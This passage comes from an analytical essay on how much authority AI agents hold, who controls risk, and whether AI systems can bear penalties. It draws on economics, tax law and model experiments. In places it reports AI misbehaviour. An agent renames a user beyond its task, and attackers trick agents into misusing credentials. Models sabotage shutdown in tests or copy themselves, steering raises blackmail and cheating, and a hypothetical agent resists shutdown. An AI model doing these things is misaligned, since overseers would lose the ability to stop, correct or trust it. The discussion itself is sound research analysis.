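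Another worry is scale, since a company that changes a widely used AI model may affect people in nearly every country. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their principle calls for some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide effects. The main rival, the all-subjected principle, would give a say only to those whom a decision binds. If a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country, the people downstream are affected but not subject to the laws that permit the pollution. A model's foreign users may be in the same position. The all-subjected principle is easier to apply, but it could leave out the people whom the demand for a say is supposed to help.

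### Rival ways to weight votes

People who agree on who should vote can still disagree about how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby want to weight a person's vote separately for each decision, according to how much that decision affects her. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they like.

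Suppose Ana has 6 at stake in each of two decisions, while Ben has 3 at stake in the first and nothing in the second. Under Angell and Huseby's rule, Ana wins the first vote 6–3. Under the equal-total rule, she might put half a vote into each decision, and Ben would then win the first 1–0.5 by putting his whole vote into it.

The equal-total rule prevents rich people from gaining power just because they own things in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that the rule equalises votes for their own sake, even when this gives people less control over what matters in their lives. They also deny that a billionaire's large investment must outweigh a poor community's way of life, since the amount of money at stake doesn't measure the strength of an interest. But they admit that some rich people would still have more influence overall.

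They also criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for giving priority to the worse off. On their reading, a disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects could outweigh a well-off person whose life plans depend on it. This would be true of a rule that weighted people by their disadvantage alone, but the theorem weights them by what the decision would change. With the square-root adjustment, a person who moves from 9 to 9.1 gets less than a hundredth of the weight of someone who falls from 100 to 64.

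Angell and Huseby raise a different and more damaging objection. A badly off man might sincerely support a politician whose policies make him poorer. He would then get more voting power because he is poorer, and he might use it to re-elect her. Weighting therefore cannot guarantee that the worse off will benefit, because the theorem assumes that people vote for what is actually in their interest.

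### Who measures the stakes

Whoever decides how much each person's vote counts can often decide the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that older voting systems excluded people without property partly because people thought only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. Those systems also tried to match power to stakes, but they used a terrible measure of stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the right measure of people's stakes must come from a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that an authority which builds one theory into the voting weights settles this disagreement before anyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise this conflict but argue that a good theory of justice would itself value people's interest in governing their own lives. That may be true, but it leaves open who should apply the theory. If people vote on the weights,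 those votes must also be weighted somehow, and equal votes are probably the least bad place to start.

People also have an incentive to exaggerate their stakes. If the two households that want to move the bins each claim to gain 3 instead of 1, they win 6–5. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting against their real preference, so people are tempted to lie earlier, when they report their stakes. A company that wants to release an AI model could claim that delay would be ruinous, and its opponents could claim that release would be a disaster. Neither side should get extra voting weight for such a claim without independent evidence.

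Angell and Huseby acknowledge that gathering such evidence could be difficult and intrusive. Using rough indicators that are hard to fake, such as where people live, could limit both problems. Local elections already do this by giving votes only to people who live in the area. A city could similarly give residents along a robotaxi route more say over it than people across town. This would misjudge some cases, but officials wouldn't have to investigate everybody's life.

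### Whether competence should earn votes

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they would judge public questions better. A modern version might give authority to an AI system because it predicts accidents better than any person can. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's proposal. Expertise helps people judge whether a plan will work, but it doesn't show that they understand other people's interests or want to advance them. An engineer can tell the villagers how long their bridge will last, but not how much the walk to school matters to them.

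The case for sharing decisions has one exception. If everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know, it may be reasonable to give more power to the better informed. Passengers on a plane all want to land safely, so they have little reason to demand a vote on the approach. The case for letting an AI system decide is strongest in these situations. It is much weaker when interests conflict, as they do when a system sets traffic lights and shorter queues for drivers mean longer waits for pedestrians.

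Experts may still have great influence by persuading voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this influence when voters have thought about the reasons and found them convincing, but not when it comes from manipulation, threats or bribes. By that test, an AI system helps the three households decide when it shows them how far the smell will travel, but takes some of their power if it flatters them into agreeing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they have no practical way to measure the difference between these kinds of influence.

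## How to measure the authority an AI system holds

One way to measure an AI system's authority is to estimate how large a loss it could cause before anyone stopped it. This takes four questions:

1. What may the system do under its instructions and permissions?
2. What can it actually do with the access it has?
3. Who can reverse its actions, and how quickly?
4. What is the largest loss it could cause before somebody steps in?

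Companies usually have a list of permissions on file, but the list can badly understate what the system could do.

### Permission and ability

Suppose the manufacturer allows its parts-buying agent to place orders of up to $5,000 each with approved suppliers. The agent's login to the purchasing system also lets it add suppliers to the approved list, though nobody intended this.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment that put agents in a simulated workplace. One agent couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it renamed another user to match. Renaming a user would have appeared on a list of everything the agent's access allowed, but not on a list of its tasks.

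Outsiders may also exploit an agent's access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an attacker can trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials. The manufacturer should therefore count what other people could get the agent to do, as well as what it might do by itself.

The $5,000 cap limits how much the agent spends, but not how much harm it can do. A $4 bracket can injure someone as badly as a $4,000 motor, so the agent could cause a $2,000,000 injury while spending far less than its cap.

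### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a subordinate with no formal authority can end up with real authority. In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The chance that he has real authority is therefore

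chance that the subordinate is informed × chance that the principal is not

Approving without checking is sensible in this model, provided that the two of them want reasonably similar things.

Suppose a manager must approve all 1,000 of the agent's orders each month. Examining an order properly takes two minutes and she has five hours a month, so she examines 150 orders and approves the other 850 unread. If the agent always has a proposal ready, it has real authority over 85% of the orders, although formally it decides nothing. She can improve on this by examining the most dangerous orders first, but only if she can tell which ones they are.

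Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. Company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. Software can make both problems worse because it can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. To prevent this, they recommend letting low-risk tasks run without interruption and requiring a written justification when the system is uncertain or encounters something unexpected. They also warn against including a person merely to take the blame.

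Formal authority can still be useful to someone who knows very little. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who refuses to approve anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful options. The manager could similarly reject any order without a safety certificate. This works only if she can easily verify the certificate, so a document written by the agent would not be enough.

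In their model, a subordinate who is checked closely expects his boss to overrule him, so he puts less effort into finding good projects. That is a strong reason to give employees some freedom. It may not apply to an AI agent, whose effort may not depend on whether its choices are overruled. If it doesn't, the case for close checking is stronger for AI agents than for people.

### Control over the options

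If 40 suppliers sell a bracket and an AI agent shows a manager three, the agent has rejected 37, however carefully she examines those three. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this "selection power". It includes control over which options exist, which of them reach the decision-maker and how the system describes them.

The two researchers, who work at the bank Santander, propose taking most of this power away from the AI agent. A fixed program draws up a long list of options, and the agent may score and explain them but not remove any. Another fixed program filters the list and makes the final selection partly by lottery. A last check blocks any option that doesn't come with arguments both for and against it.

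De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this design on 15 simulated financial tasks, using attacks meant to favour particular options. With every protection switched on, about 45% of the attacks still succeeded. Across all versions of the system, inflating an option's scores worked 83% of the time, while trying to change the order of the options never worked. They conclude that the design stops an agent from guaranteeing an outcome. That may be true, but the most favoured option still appeared in more than 81% of runs on average, so the agent probably kept a lot of influence. Some options may also have appeared often because they were good. The tests were small and involved no human decision-makers, so they cannot show how much the agent would sway a real manager.

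As a simpler test, the manufacturer could take a sample of orders, have a human buyer independently search for suppliers, and compare the results with the agent's shortlist. If the agent regularly leaves out good suppliers, it has more authority than it appears to have under the approval process.

### Decisions that no instruction covers

Nobody can write instructions for every situation. Suppose the agent has to order a bracket that is out of stock everywhere, and it has no instructions about substitutes. Economists call the power to decide in such cases a residual control right. Here, the software's default settings determine who holds that right. The agent holds it if the default is to order the closest match, and the buyer holds it if the default is to stop and ask the buyer.

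Miehling and colleagues suggest how people and agents could divide these rights. Agents would keep decisions too urgent for people, such as swerving to avoid a crash. They would also keep heavy computation, routine choices with limited risk, and choices that depend on information only the agent has. People would keep long-term strategy, new tasks that require value judgements, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks. An agent that was unsure could pass the decision to a person.

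Under this division, the buyer should choose the substitute bracket, because a weak one could injure someone. Other decisions fit both lists. A car may have to swerve within a second, and the swerve could kill a pedestrian. No person could take over in time, so people have to control the car's behavior beforehand, perhaps by limiting its speed near schools.

Miehling and colleagues note that, in ordinary contracts, who holds residual control usually depends on bargaining power, information and expertise, as well as on who carries the risk.

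Sometimes another company controls whether an agent can act. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that act through a person's account on a digital platform, and treats the platform's power to ban them as a residual control right. In its economic model, people invest less in useful automation when platforms can ban agents freely. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, the companies that provide them invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. The paper proposes protecting access only for certified agents and letting platforms refuse the rest. In the manufacturer's case, a supplier's website might be able to stop the agent even when the manufacturer does not.

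### Reversing a decision

The power to reverse a decision is worth little if using it costs more than the mistake. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets a subordinate start projects without permission but can stop them later at a high cost, so she stops only those bad enough to justify it. If cancelling an order costs the manufacturer $400, the agent effectively has the final say on any mistaken order that would cost the manufacturer less than $400.

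Reversal also becomes harder with time, as a wrong part shows:

| When the manufacturer notices | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Before dispatch | Cancel the order within minutes |
| After delivery | Return the part within days |
| After selling products that contain the part | Recall them over several weeks, and probably miss some |
| After an injury | Pay compensation and try to prevent more injuries |

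Switching off the agent stops new orders, but it does nothing about dangerous parts that customers already have.

Tomašev and colleagues propose setting an agent's permissions partly by criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and partly by reversibility (how fully the effects can be undone). Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it is not. An agent could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo and unlikely to do much harm. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would receive permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

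They would treat failures in a similar way. If a reversible task fails, the system could automatically give it to another agent, but it should stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

The parts-buying agent could therefore have standing permission to reorder printer paper, but would need separate permission to buy a bracket that holds a heavy load, even if the bracket is cheaper.

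### The largest loss before anyone stops it

For the parts-buying agent at one firm, the procedure gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What may it do? | Order from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 per order |
| What can it actually do? | Add suppliers to the approved list as well |
| Who can reverse its actions? | The manufacturer, easily before dispatch but only through a recall after sale |
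| What is its largest single loss? | $2,000,000 |

Suppose 50 firms use copies of the agent, and every copy misreads the same load rating. If this fault injures one person at each firm before anyone notices, the total loss is 50 × $2,000,000 = $100,000,000. A manufacturer that examined only its own agent would miss this total. Whoever can update all 50 copies has authority over the full $100,000,000, while each manufacturer controls only its own $2,000,000. Anyone matching a limit to money posted in advance would need to know which figure to use.

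A shared fault can make the worst case far larger without changing the average loss. Without the safety check, each firm has a 3 in 1,000 chance of an injury each month, so the 50 firms together lose an average of $300,000 a month. If the injuries are unrelated, the chance of two or more in the same month is only about 1%. If a shared fault causes all of them at once, the firms have a 3 in 1,000 chance each month of losing $100 million together. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that relying on a few underlying AI models could create a single point of failure.

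Many small permissions can also add up to large authority. Without the check, each order has about a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an injury, for an average loss of $6. Hardly anyone would ask a manager to review a $6 risk. But 50 firms place 600,000 orders a year, so the expected annual total is nearly two injuries and a loss of $3.6 million. Miehling and colleagues raise this problem for automated decisions in general, and leave open how to detect the risk as it builds up.

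Permissions can become more dangerous in combination. An agent that can add suppliers does little harm if one person places the orders and another inspects the parts. An agent that can do all three jobs could buy an untested part from an unknown supplier and send it to the assembly line without human review. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want organisations to check the combined effect of the permissions they grant. They also say that an agent passing part of a job to another agent should hand over only the permissions needed for that part.

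Anyone using this measure must decide how unlikely a loss has to be before they ignore it. A wrong bracket could conceivably bring down a crane on a crowded street and cost far more than $2,000,000. If every imaginable accident counts, nearly every system has enormous authority and the measure is of little use. But a company could make its agent look safe by ignoring too many possible losses, so it should state its cut-off openly.

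### A legal test for control and the means to pay

The procedure estimates how much authority a system has, but someone must still work out which company is responsible for the system and whether that company could pay for a loss. The OECD's transfer-pricing test offers a way to answer both questions.

HMRC sets out the test in six steps:

1. Identify the specific risks that matter to the business.
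2. Read the contracts to see which company is supposed to carry each risk.
3. Find out which companies control the risk in practice and could afford it.
4. Compare the contracts with what the companies actually do.
5. Reallocate the risk if the company carrying it lacks control or money.
6. Price the transaction on that basis.

To control a risk, a company must be able to decide whether to take it on and how to respond to it, and must actually make those decisions. It can pay someone else to do the daily work of reducing the risk, as long as it sets the goals, judges the results and can end the contract. It doesn't have to control the cause of the risk. The OECD explains in its 2022 guidelines (*TPG2022 Chapter I paragraph 1.67*) that a group usually can't influence commodity price cycles but can still choose how to respond, for example by changing how much it produces.

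Financial capacity means having access to enough money to take on the risk or pass it to someone else, to pay for reducing it, and to bear any loss. This can include money the company could realistically borrow.

The test requires more than formal approval. In one HMRC example, a company owns a technology but has only one representative on the committee directing its development. If that person is a marketing executive with no relevant experience, the company may have no control over the development risk. HMRC also questions whether one director really controls a group's strategic programmes if he would have had to make complex decisions with little time to gather information. The manager who has five hours for 1,000 orders is in much the same position.

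The freedom a board leaves its managers also matters. If the board sets narrow rules, it may control the risk through them, but if the rules are broad, the managers working within them may control it instead. Similarly, a manufacturer that specifies the exact bracket and supplier has made the decision itself, while one that asks for "a suitable bracket" has left much of it to the agent.

Suppose the manufacturer sets up a subsidiary with $100,000 and no staff, and signs a contract that makes the subsidiary responsible for all losses from wrong parts. The manufacturer still approves the suppliers and decides whether to run the safety check. The subsidiary neither controls the risk nor has the money to cover the losses, so the test would assign the risk back to the manufacturer for tax purposes.

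However, the test may not cover the injuries in this example. It applies only to "economically significant" risks, which HMRC takes to mean risks that a business cannot largely remove without giving up much of its potential profit. A factory fire doesn't normally qualify, because the owner can insure against it. For the same reason, the test might exclude an injury that the manufacturer could cheaply insure against, even if the injury was serious for the victim.

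The test also sets no minimum level of control, so it helps to identify who has authority but doesn't measure how much they have. It can allocate a risk only to a company. If an AI agent makes all the daily decisions, anyone using the test has to look for the company that chose the agent, set its limits and can switch it off.

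## How to tell whether an AI system can bear consequences

The tax test can allocate a risk only to a company, so it doesn't settle whether the parts-buying agent could carry some of the risk itself. If the agent would lose something when its orders go wrong, it could meet the demand for exposure itself. Otherwise, a person or company has to be exposed in its place.

People who discuss penalties for AI systems usually mean one of six losses: shutdown, deletion, retraining, loss of computing power or money, loss of reputation, and suffering. Most of these are fairly easy to impose, but it is harder to tell whether the loss falls on the system or only on its owner.

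### Six things an AI system might lose

**Shutdown** is a loss to an agent only if it leaves one of the agent's goals unachieved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that this depends on what we count as the agent. If every copy of a model shares the same goals, ending one conversation barely hinders those goals, because the other copies can keep pursuing them. But if each conversation has its own goal, such as helping one user finish a tax return, ending the conversation defeats that goal. Several models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in tests, but this doesn't show that they value their own existence. They may have done it to finish their task, which a model can't do once it is switched off.

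**Deletion** removes the stored model as well as the running copies. If someone has kept a backup, the model has only been switched off temporarily. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does), partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this promise will have the desired effect only if the goals belong to the weights. It also matters whether a system wants to do something itself or only wants it done. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and if an AI system has goals like this, deletion is a loss to it even if a thousand copies survive. If the system only wants a job done, deletion isn't a loss to it as long as a surviving copy can do the job.

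**Retraining** can change a system's goals. By its current goals, that is a loss, because a system is unlikely to achieve a goal it has stopped pursuing. But retraining is a consequence for the agent that did the harm only if that agent still exists afterward. Otherwise, it is like dismissing a careless buyer and giving his name badge to a better one, which helps the company but teaches the first buyer nothing.

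**Loss of computing power or money** is a loss to the agent only if the agent controls the resource, needs it for its goals and can't easily replace it. Suppose the manufacturer halves the parts-buying agent's budget after a bad order. If the agent's goal is to fill as many orders as possible, it will now achieve less. If its goal is to carry out the instructions it receives, it may still achieve that goal fully, because it will receive fewer instructions. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI systems partly so that the systems would have resources that matter to their goals.

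**Loss of reputation** affects only those who can't leave their reputation behind. Hu and Rong cite research showing that reputation stops working when people can easily drop one name and take another. Bad reviews of the parts-buying agent would hurt the firm that sells it, but the firm could release the same software under a new name. The agent itself would bear the loss only if its record followed it, people gave it less to do as a result, and this hindered its goals.

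**Suffering** doesn't require a further goal. If a system could feel pain, the pain would be bad for it even if it never acted differently afterwards. But the system would have to be conscious, and some of its states would have to feel bad. Philosophers call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state its valence. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes this from "functional" valence, which a state has if it affects thought and action as pleasure or pain would, whether or not the system feels anything. On a common view, a system needs functional valence to suffer, but having it isn't enough.

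### Four conditions for a penalty to register

Hu and Rong use "pain" to mean any signal that makes a lasting system act differently in future, whether or not it hurts. To receive such a signal, the system needs what they call a body, which could be made of software. It must meet four conditions, which a cook who burns her hand on a pan easily meets:

- **Boundary.** There is a definite thing that the harm happens to. The burn happens to the cook and not to the kitchen.
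- **A place where effects accumulate.** This burn joins her memories of earlier ones.
- **Consolidation.** The experience becomes a lasting change in her, so she still has the lesson next month.
- **Changed future behaviour.** She picks up the next hot pan with a cloth.

They derive these conditions from the usual reasons for punishment. In their view, deterrence and rehabilitation need all four. Retribution needs at least a boundary and a place where effects accumulate, because the one who did wrong must be the one punished. Incapacitation, which means stopping an offender from acting, needs little consolidation, because confinement works even on a prisoner who has learned nothing.

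Hu and Rong conclude that current language-model agents fail all four conditions. An agent combines a model trained on text with instructions, tools, memory and passwords. Operators can swap any of these parts, and users can often talk the model out of its safety training, so Hu and Rong see no boundary. They also see no fixed place for effects to accumulate, because operators can wipe the memory and copy the model. In one experiment they cite, two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Nothing consolidates, because the weights stay the same while people use the model. Telling a model about its punishment only adds words to its prompt, and the punishment disappears if someone deletes them.

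An AI agent's parts can be swapped, which is a better reason to doubt that it has a boundary than its being open to persuasion. If a manufacturer replaced the agent's underlying model but kept its memory and passwords, it would be hard to say whether the same agent was still there to answer for its earlier orders. Being open to persuasion is a weak reason because con artists also talk people out of their principles, and nobody concludes that the victims have no boundary.

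The verdict as a whole fits an agent that starts every task afresh, but many agents no longer do. Arbel and colleagues describe current agents as receiving stored memories along with their instructions, and developers can also keep training a model after its release. Both features change the result:

| Condition | No memory, fixed weights | Memory kept between tasks | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
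| Boundary | Unclear | Unclear, since operators can copy or move the memory | Unclear, since developers can copy the weights |
| Place where effects accumulate | No | Yes, until someone clears it | Yes, in the weights |
| Consolidation | No | Partly, as stored notes | Yes, unless later training erases it |
| Changed future behaviour | Only within the task | Yes, if the agent uses the notes | Yes, if the training works |

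Suppose a bracket cracks and the manufacturer records the failure in the agent's memory. The next month, the agent avoids the bracket's supplier, so the failure has had a lasting effect on what the agent does. Hu and Rong would reply that someone could clear, edit or ignore the memory. They also cite research in which further training made models forget earlier knowledge, and safety training was especially fragile.

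These are good reasons to doubt that the lesson will last, but they don't show that the agent never received it. The claim that AI agents "fail all four" conditions is therefore too strong for agents with memory or regular retraining. Hu and Rong themselves allow that a model with fixed weights might weakly meet the last condition.

An agent's operator can erase what the agent learned from an accident, which an employer can't do to a person. Suppose that after the cracked bracket, the agent starts requiring the $3,000 safety check every month. If the manufacturer doesn't pay for injuries to outsiders, it can save the cost of the checks by restoring last month's version of the agent.

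Engineers could try to make what an AI system learns harder to undo. Hu and Rong explain that a robot body wouldn't be enough, because someone can replace the software inside it. Another idea, "mortal computation", permanently ties a program to one piece of imperfect hardware so that nobody can simply copy it. This would give the program a clearer boundary, but it still might not learn from its mistakes.

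An agent that nobody can copy, reset or delete is easier to hold to account, but harder to stop. Hu and Rong's worst case is an agent that runs on decentralised infrastructure, controls its own funds and resists shutdown. It would last long enough to be penalised, but the penalty might not change its behaviour. The operator would give up the ability to remove a dangerous system in the hope of teaching it.

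### Deterrence without feeling

Arbel and colleagues require much less of an AI system. They argue that a penalty can deter any competent system that pursues goals and knows about the penalty, whether or not it feels anything. Agents already work around obstacles by trying another tool when one fails or moving work off old hardware that is too slow. A fine is another obstacle, and a competent agent will follow a rule if breaking it would set back the agent's goals overall.

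Arbel and colleagues want to penalise AI agents directly because people can't watch everything an agent does. A shop can't foresee every crime its employees might commit, but each employee can choose not to commit one. The law therefore has to be able to penalise the employee as well as the shop, and Arbel and colleagues think the same will be true of AI agents.

Even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins, which supports the claim that a system can respond to incentives without feeling anything. Such a response is also weak evidence that a system can bear consequences, since few people would say that a bacterium has been held to account when it swims away from a toxin.

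A penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the parts-buying agent decides whether to run the safety check, and its goal is to keep its costs down. Skipping the check saves $3,000 a month and adds a 2 in 1,000 chance of an injury. If every injury led to a penalty of size S, the agent would do better to run the check only if

0.002 × S > $3,000

so S must be more than $1.5 million. If investigators trace only half of the injuries to the agent, S must be more than $3 million. An agent that controls only $100,000 would expect to lose at most $200 a month by skipping the check, so it would skip it. Such an agent responds perfectly well to incentives but has too little to lose.

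The penalty must also arrive while the agent still has goals for it to obstruct. If a copy of the agent exists for one afternoon, and its only goal is to fill that afternoon's orders cheaply, a fine next year makes no difference to it.

Finally, the penalty must reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so the law has to punish both. Similarly, a penalty on one copy of an AI agent works only if the copies that might do harm care about what happens to it.

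Arbel and colleagues are right that an announced penalty could deter an agent with no memory. The agent could read the rule at the start of every task, just as a visiting driver can obey a speed limit sign without ever having had a ticket. This conflicts with Hu and Rong's claim that deterrence needs all four conditions. They reason that a future penalty can't deter an agent unless the agent can carry the threat forward in time.

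Hu and Rong have the better argument about unforeseen mistakes. If the agent misreads a load rating, it doesn't detect the risk of a penalty, so the threat gives it no reason to change the order. To prevent the next injury, someone has to correct the fault in a way that lasts.

### Experiments with threats, tips and stipulated pain

Some users believe that a model works harder if they threaten it or offer it a tip. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam-style questions. Neither threats nor tips generally changed scores significantly, although they could help or hurt on individual questions. This is only weak evidence that models don't care about stakes, because a model that is already doing its best can't improve, however much it stands to lose.

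A choice between two goods is a better test. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine language models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In one version, choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They described the intensity either with a number from 1 to 10 or with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (or "exhilarating", for pleasure), and ran each prompt 50 times. When neither pain nor pleasure was involved, every model chose 3 every time.

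Four of the nine models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+) made a clear trade-off in at least one version, switching most of their answers away from 3 once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level. On the numerical scale, each extra point of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 80% for GPT-4o and 10% for a small Llama model.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, which Keeling and colleagues think may result from training them to be cautious. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, so it probably misunderstood the scale. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, once on the grounds that it wouldn't encourage self-harm "even hypothetically". Such refusals can look like an aversion to pain even if they come from a rule against discussing harm.

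These models are all old now, but later researchers have reused the game. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with losses that might matter more to software: less computing hardware, restricted abilities, shutdown, deletion and more human oversight. They also offered free time as a reward. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 runs at each of 11 intensity levels.

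This gave 48 combinations of a model and a loss or reward. In 23 of them, the intensity of the loss or reward had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 as coherent trade-offs, and found no trade-off in 26. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, responded only to deletion. It gave up points at even the smallest chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the chance reached about 50%.

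The figure of 5 may be too low. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10. GPT-4o failed this test for restricted abilities even though the rate at which it chose one option varied by 90 percentage points. With only 50 runs at each level, chance alone could produce a small step in the wrong direction. Still, most combinations showed no trade-off, so a threat that works on one model may not work on another.

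Models might also avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from scoring in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the current round was the last, which should have reduced their aversion if they were protecting future points. The results didn't fit that pattern, but the test used only 10 runs at each level, so it can't rule the explanation out.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, as it played the original game. From the first layers on, this activity perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts. But the prompts contained different words, and a simple count of those words also largely separated them. More usefully, artificially strengthening the internal difference between pleasure and pain shifted the model's preference between options 2 and 3, so the model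 seems to use this information when it chooses. However, it avoided option 3 almost completely at every level of pain, so it was hardly weighing the pain against the points.

### Responding to a loss and having one

In all these games, the researchers only described the losses. No model lost any hardware for choosing 3, and there is no reason to think the word "excruciating" caused any pain. The experiments therefore show that some models respond to descriptions of loss, but not whether the models have anything to lose.

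Keeling and colleagues suggest that a model might imitate human choices by representing how strongly pain would motivate a person, without being motivated by pain itself. Similarly, a novelist can work out what a frightened character would do without being frightened. Keeling and colleagues also warn that trade-offs are weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in an animal, because an animal's body and nervous system resemble ours.

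In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they found the pattern of internal activity that set its stories apart from the rest. Williams reports that the main difference among these patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The patterns also shifted when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain and the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous.

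These patterns affect what the model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on tasks. Strengthening "loving" made it more likely to flatter users. But strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the behaviour didn't simply depend on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

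The model also used the same patterns to represent emotions in its own side of a conversation, in the user and in characters in a story. This counts against reading them as the model's own feelings, since a person's fear is different from her belief that a friend is afraid. Williams argues that real valence must in some sense be "mine", and that these patterns seem to lack that quality. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these influence its behaviour, without claiming that it feels emotions as people do.

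Another sign of valence is that a system seeks more of a good state or less of a bad one. Williams describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues (2026) that gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models were more likely to use it in the kinds of conversation they tended to rate as less happy, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others. This is closer to escaping a loss than anything in the points game, because using the tool would end the conversation. But a model trained to recognise inappropriate requests might end such conversations and call them unhappy without finding them unpleasant.

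People also take painkillers, which remove the pain without treating the injury. According to Williams, none of the three main studies he reviews tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state in this way.

There is better evidence that some models have an internal scale of value. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in Gemma-3-27B that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Strengthening it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise reject. But the same method had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the pattern from Gemma hardly changed its ordinary choices. Even a reliable scale of value wouldn't establish that a model can suffer because, as Williams points out, a calm chess player can notice that she is losing without feeling bad about it.

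Showing that penalties deter an AI agent would take a different kind of evidence, which is still missing. Researchers could give an agent a long-running goal and a real budget, take away part of the budget after a specified mistake, and check whether the agent achieves less and takes more care. They would also need to give other agents only a warning. If the warning alone had the same effect, the agents would be responding to the description of the penalty, which may be all that deterrence needs. But the agents must keep believing the warning, which will be difficult if nobody ever carries it out.

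### Whether responsibility requires vulnerability

Some philosophers think that an agent that can't be hurt can't be responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to punish them, and punishment must be able to make them suffer. He concluded that because autonomous weapons can't suffer, we can't hold them responsible for the people they kill.

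Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also argue that the more important gap between people and AI systems is in vulnerability, since people are vulnerable to one another in a way that AI systems are not. Critics often focus instead on AI systems' lack of the self-knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often lack these too, yet we still hold one another responsible, partly because doing so helps us become better agents. A colleague who lets you down can be hurt by your anger and may try to win back your trust. The parts-buying agent can produce an apology, but it can't be hurt by your anger.

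Hu and Rong cite patients with damage to one part of the brain who played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose between risky and safer options. The patients could explain the rules and predict the results, yet they kept making harmful choices. Hu and Rong conclude that knowing about a bad outcome isn't enough without a bodily signal that holds a person back. But this evidence is about how human brains turn knowledge into restraint, and software may not need to work the same way. For example, a purchasing system that automatically blocks any bracket without a safety certificate restrains the agent without such a signal.

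Companies are a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires suffering. A company has no feelings, yet courts fine it and the public blames it. Sparrow's defenders can reply that a company is made up of people who can lose their jobs or savings. That is true, but it suggests only that somebody connected to an AI system must be vulnerable, and that person could be the system's owner.

A dying billionaire who commits fraud in his last week and doesn't care what anyone thinks has almost nothing to lose, because no court will reach him in time. We still hold him responsible, presumably because he understood what he was doing and chose to do it. Vallor and Vierkant could answer that he learned to be responsible over a lifetime in which others could hurt him. An AI system has no such history, unless its training counts as one.

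The argument from vulnerability is therefore most convincing against retribution, which aims to make the wrongdoer suffer. It has less force against deterrence and none against removal, so someone could accept everything Sparrow says about blame and still want an AI agent to face penalties.

### The moral cost of a system that can suffer

If an AI system could suffer, punishing it would raise the same moral questions as punishing a person or an animal. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, or artificial conscious experience, because developers might unintentionally create beings that suffer.

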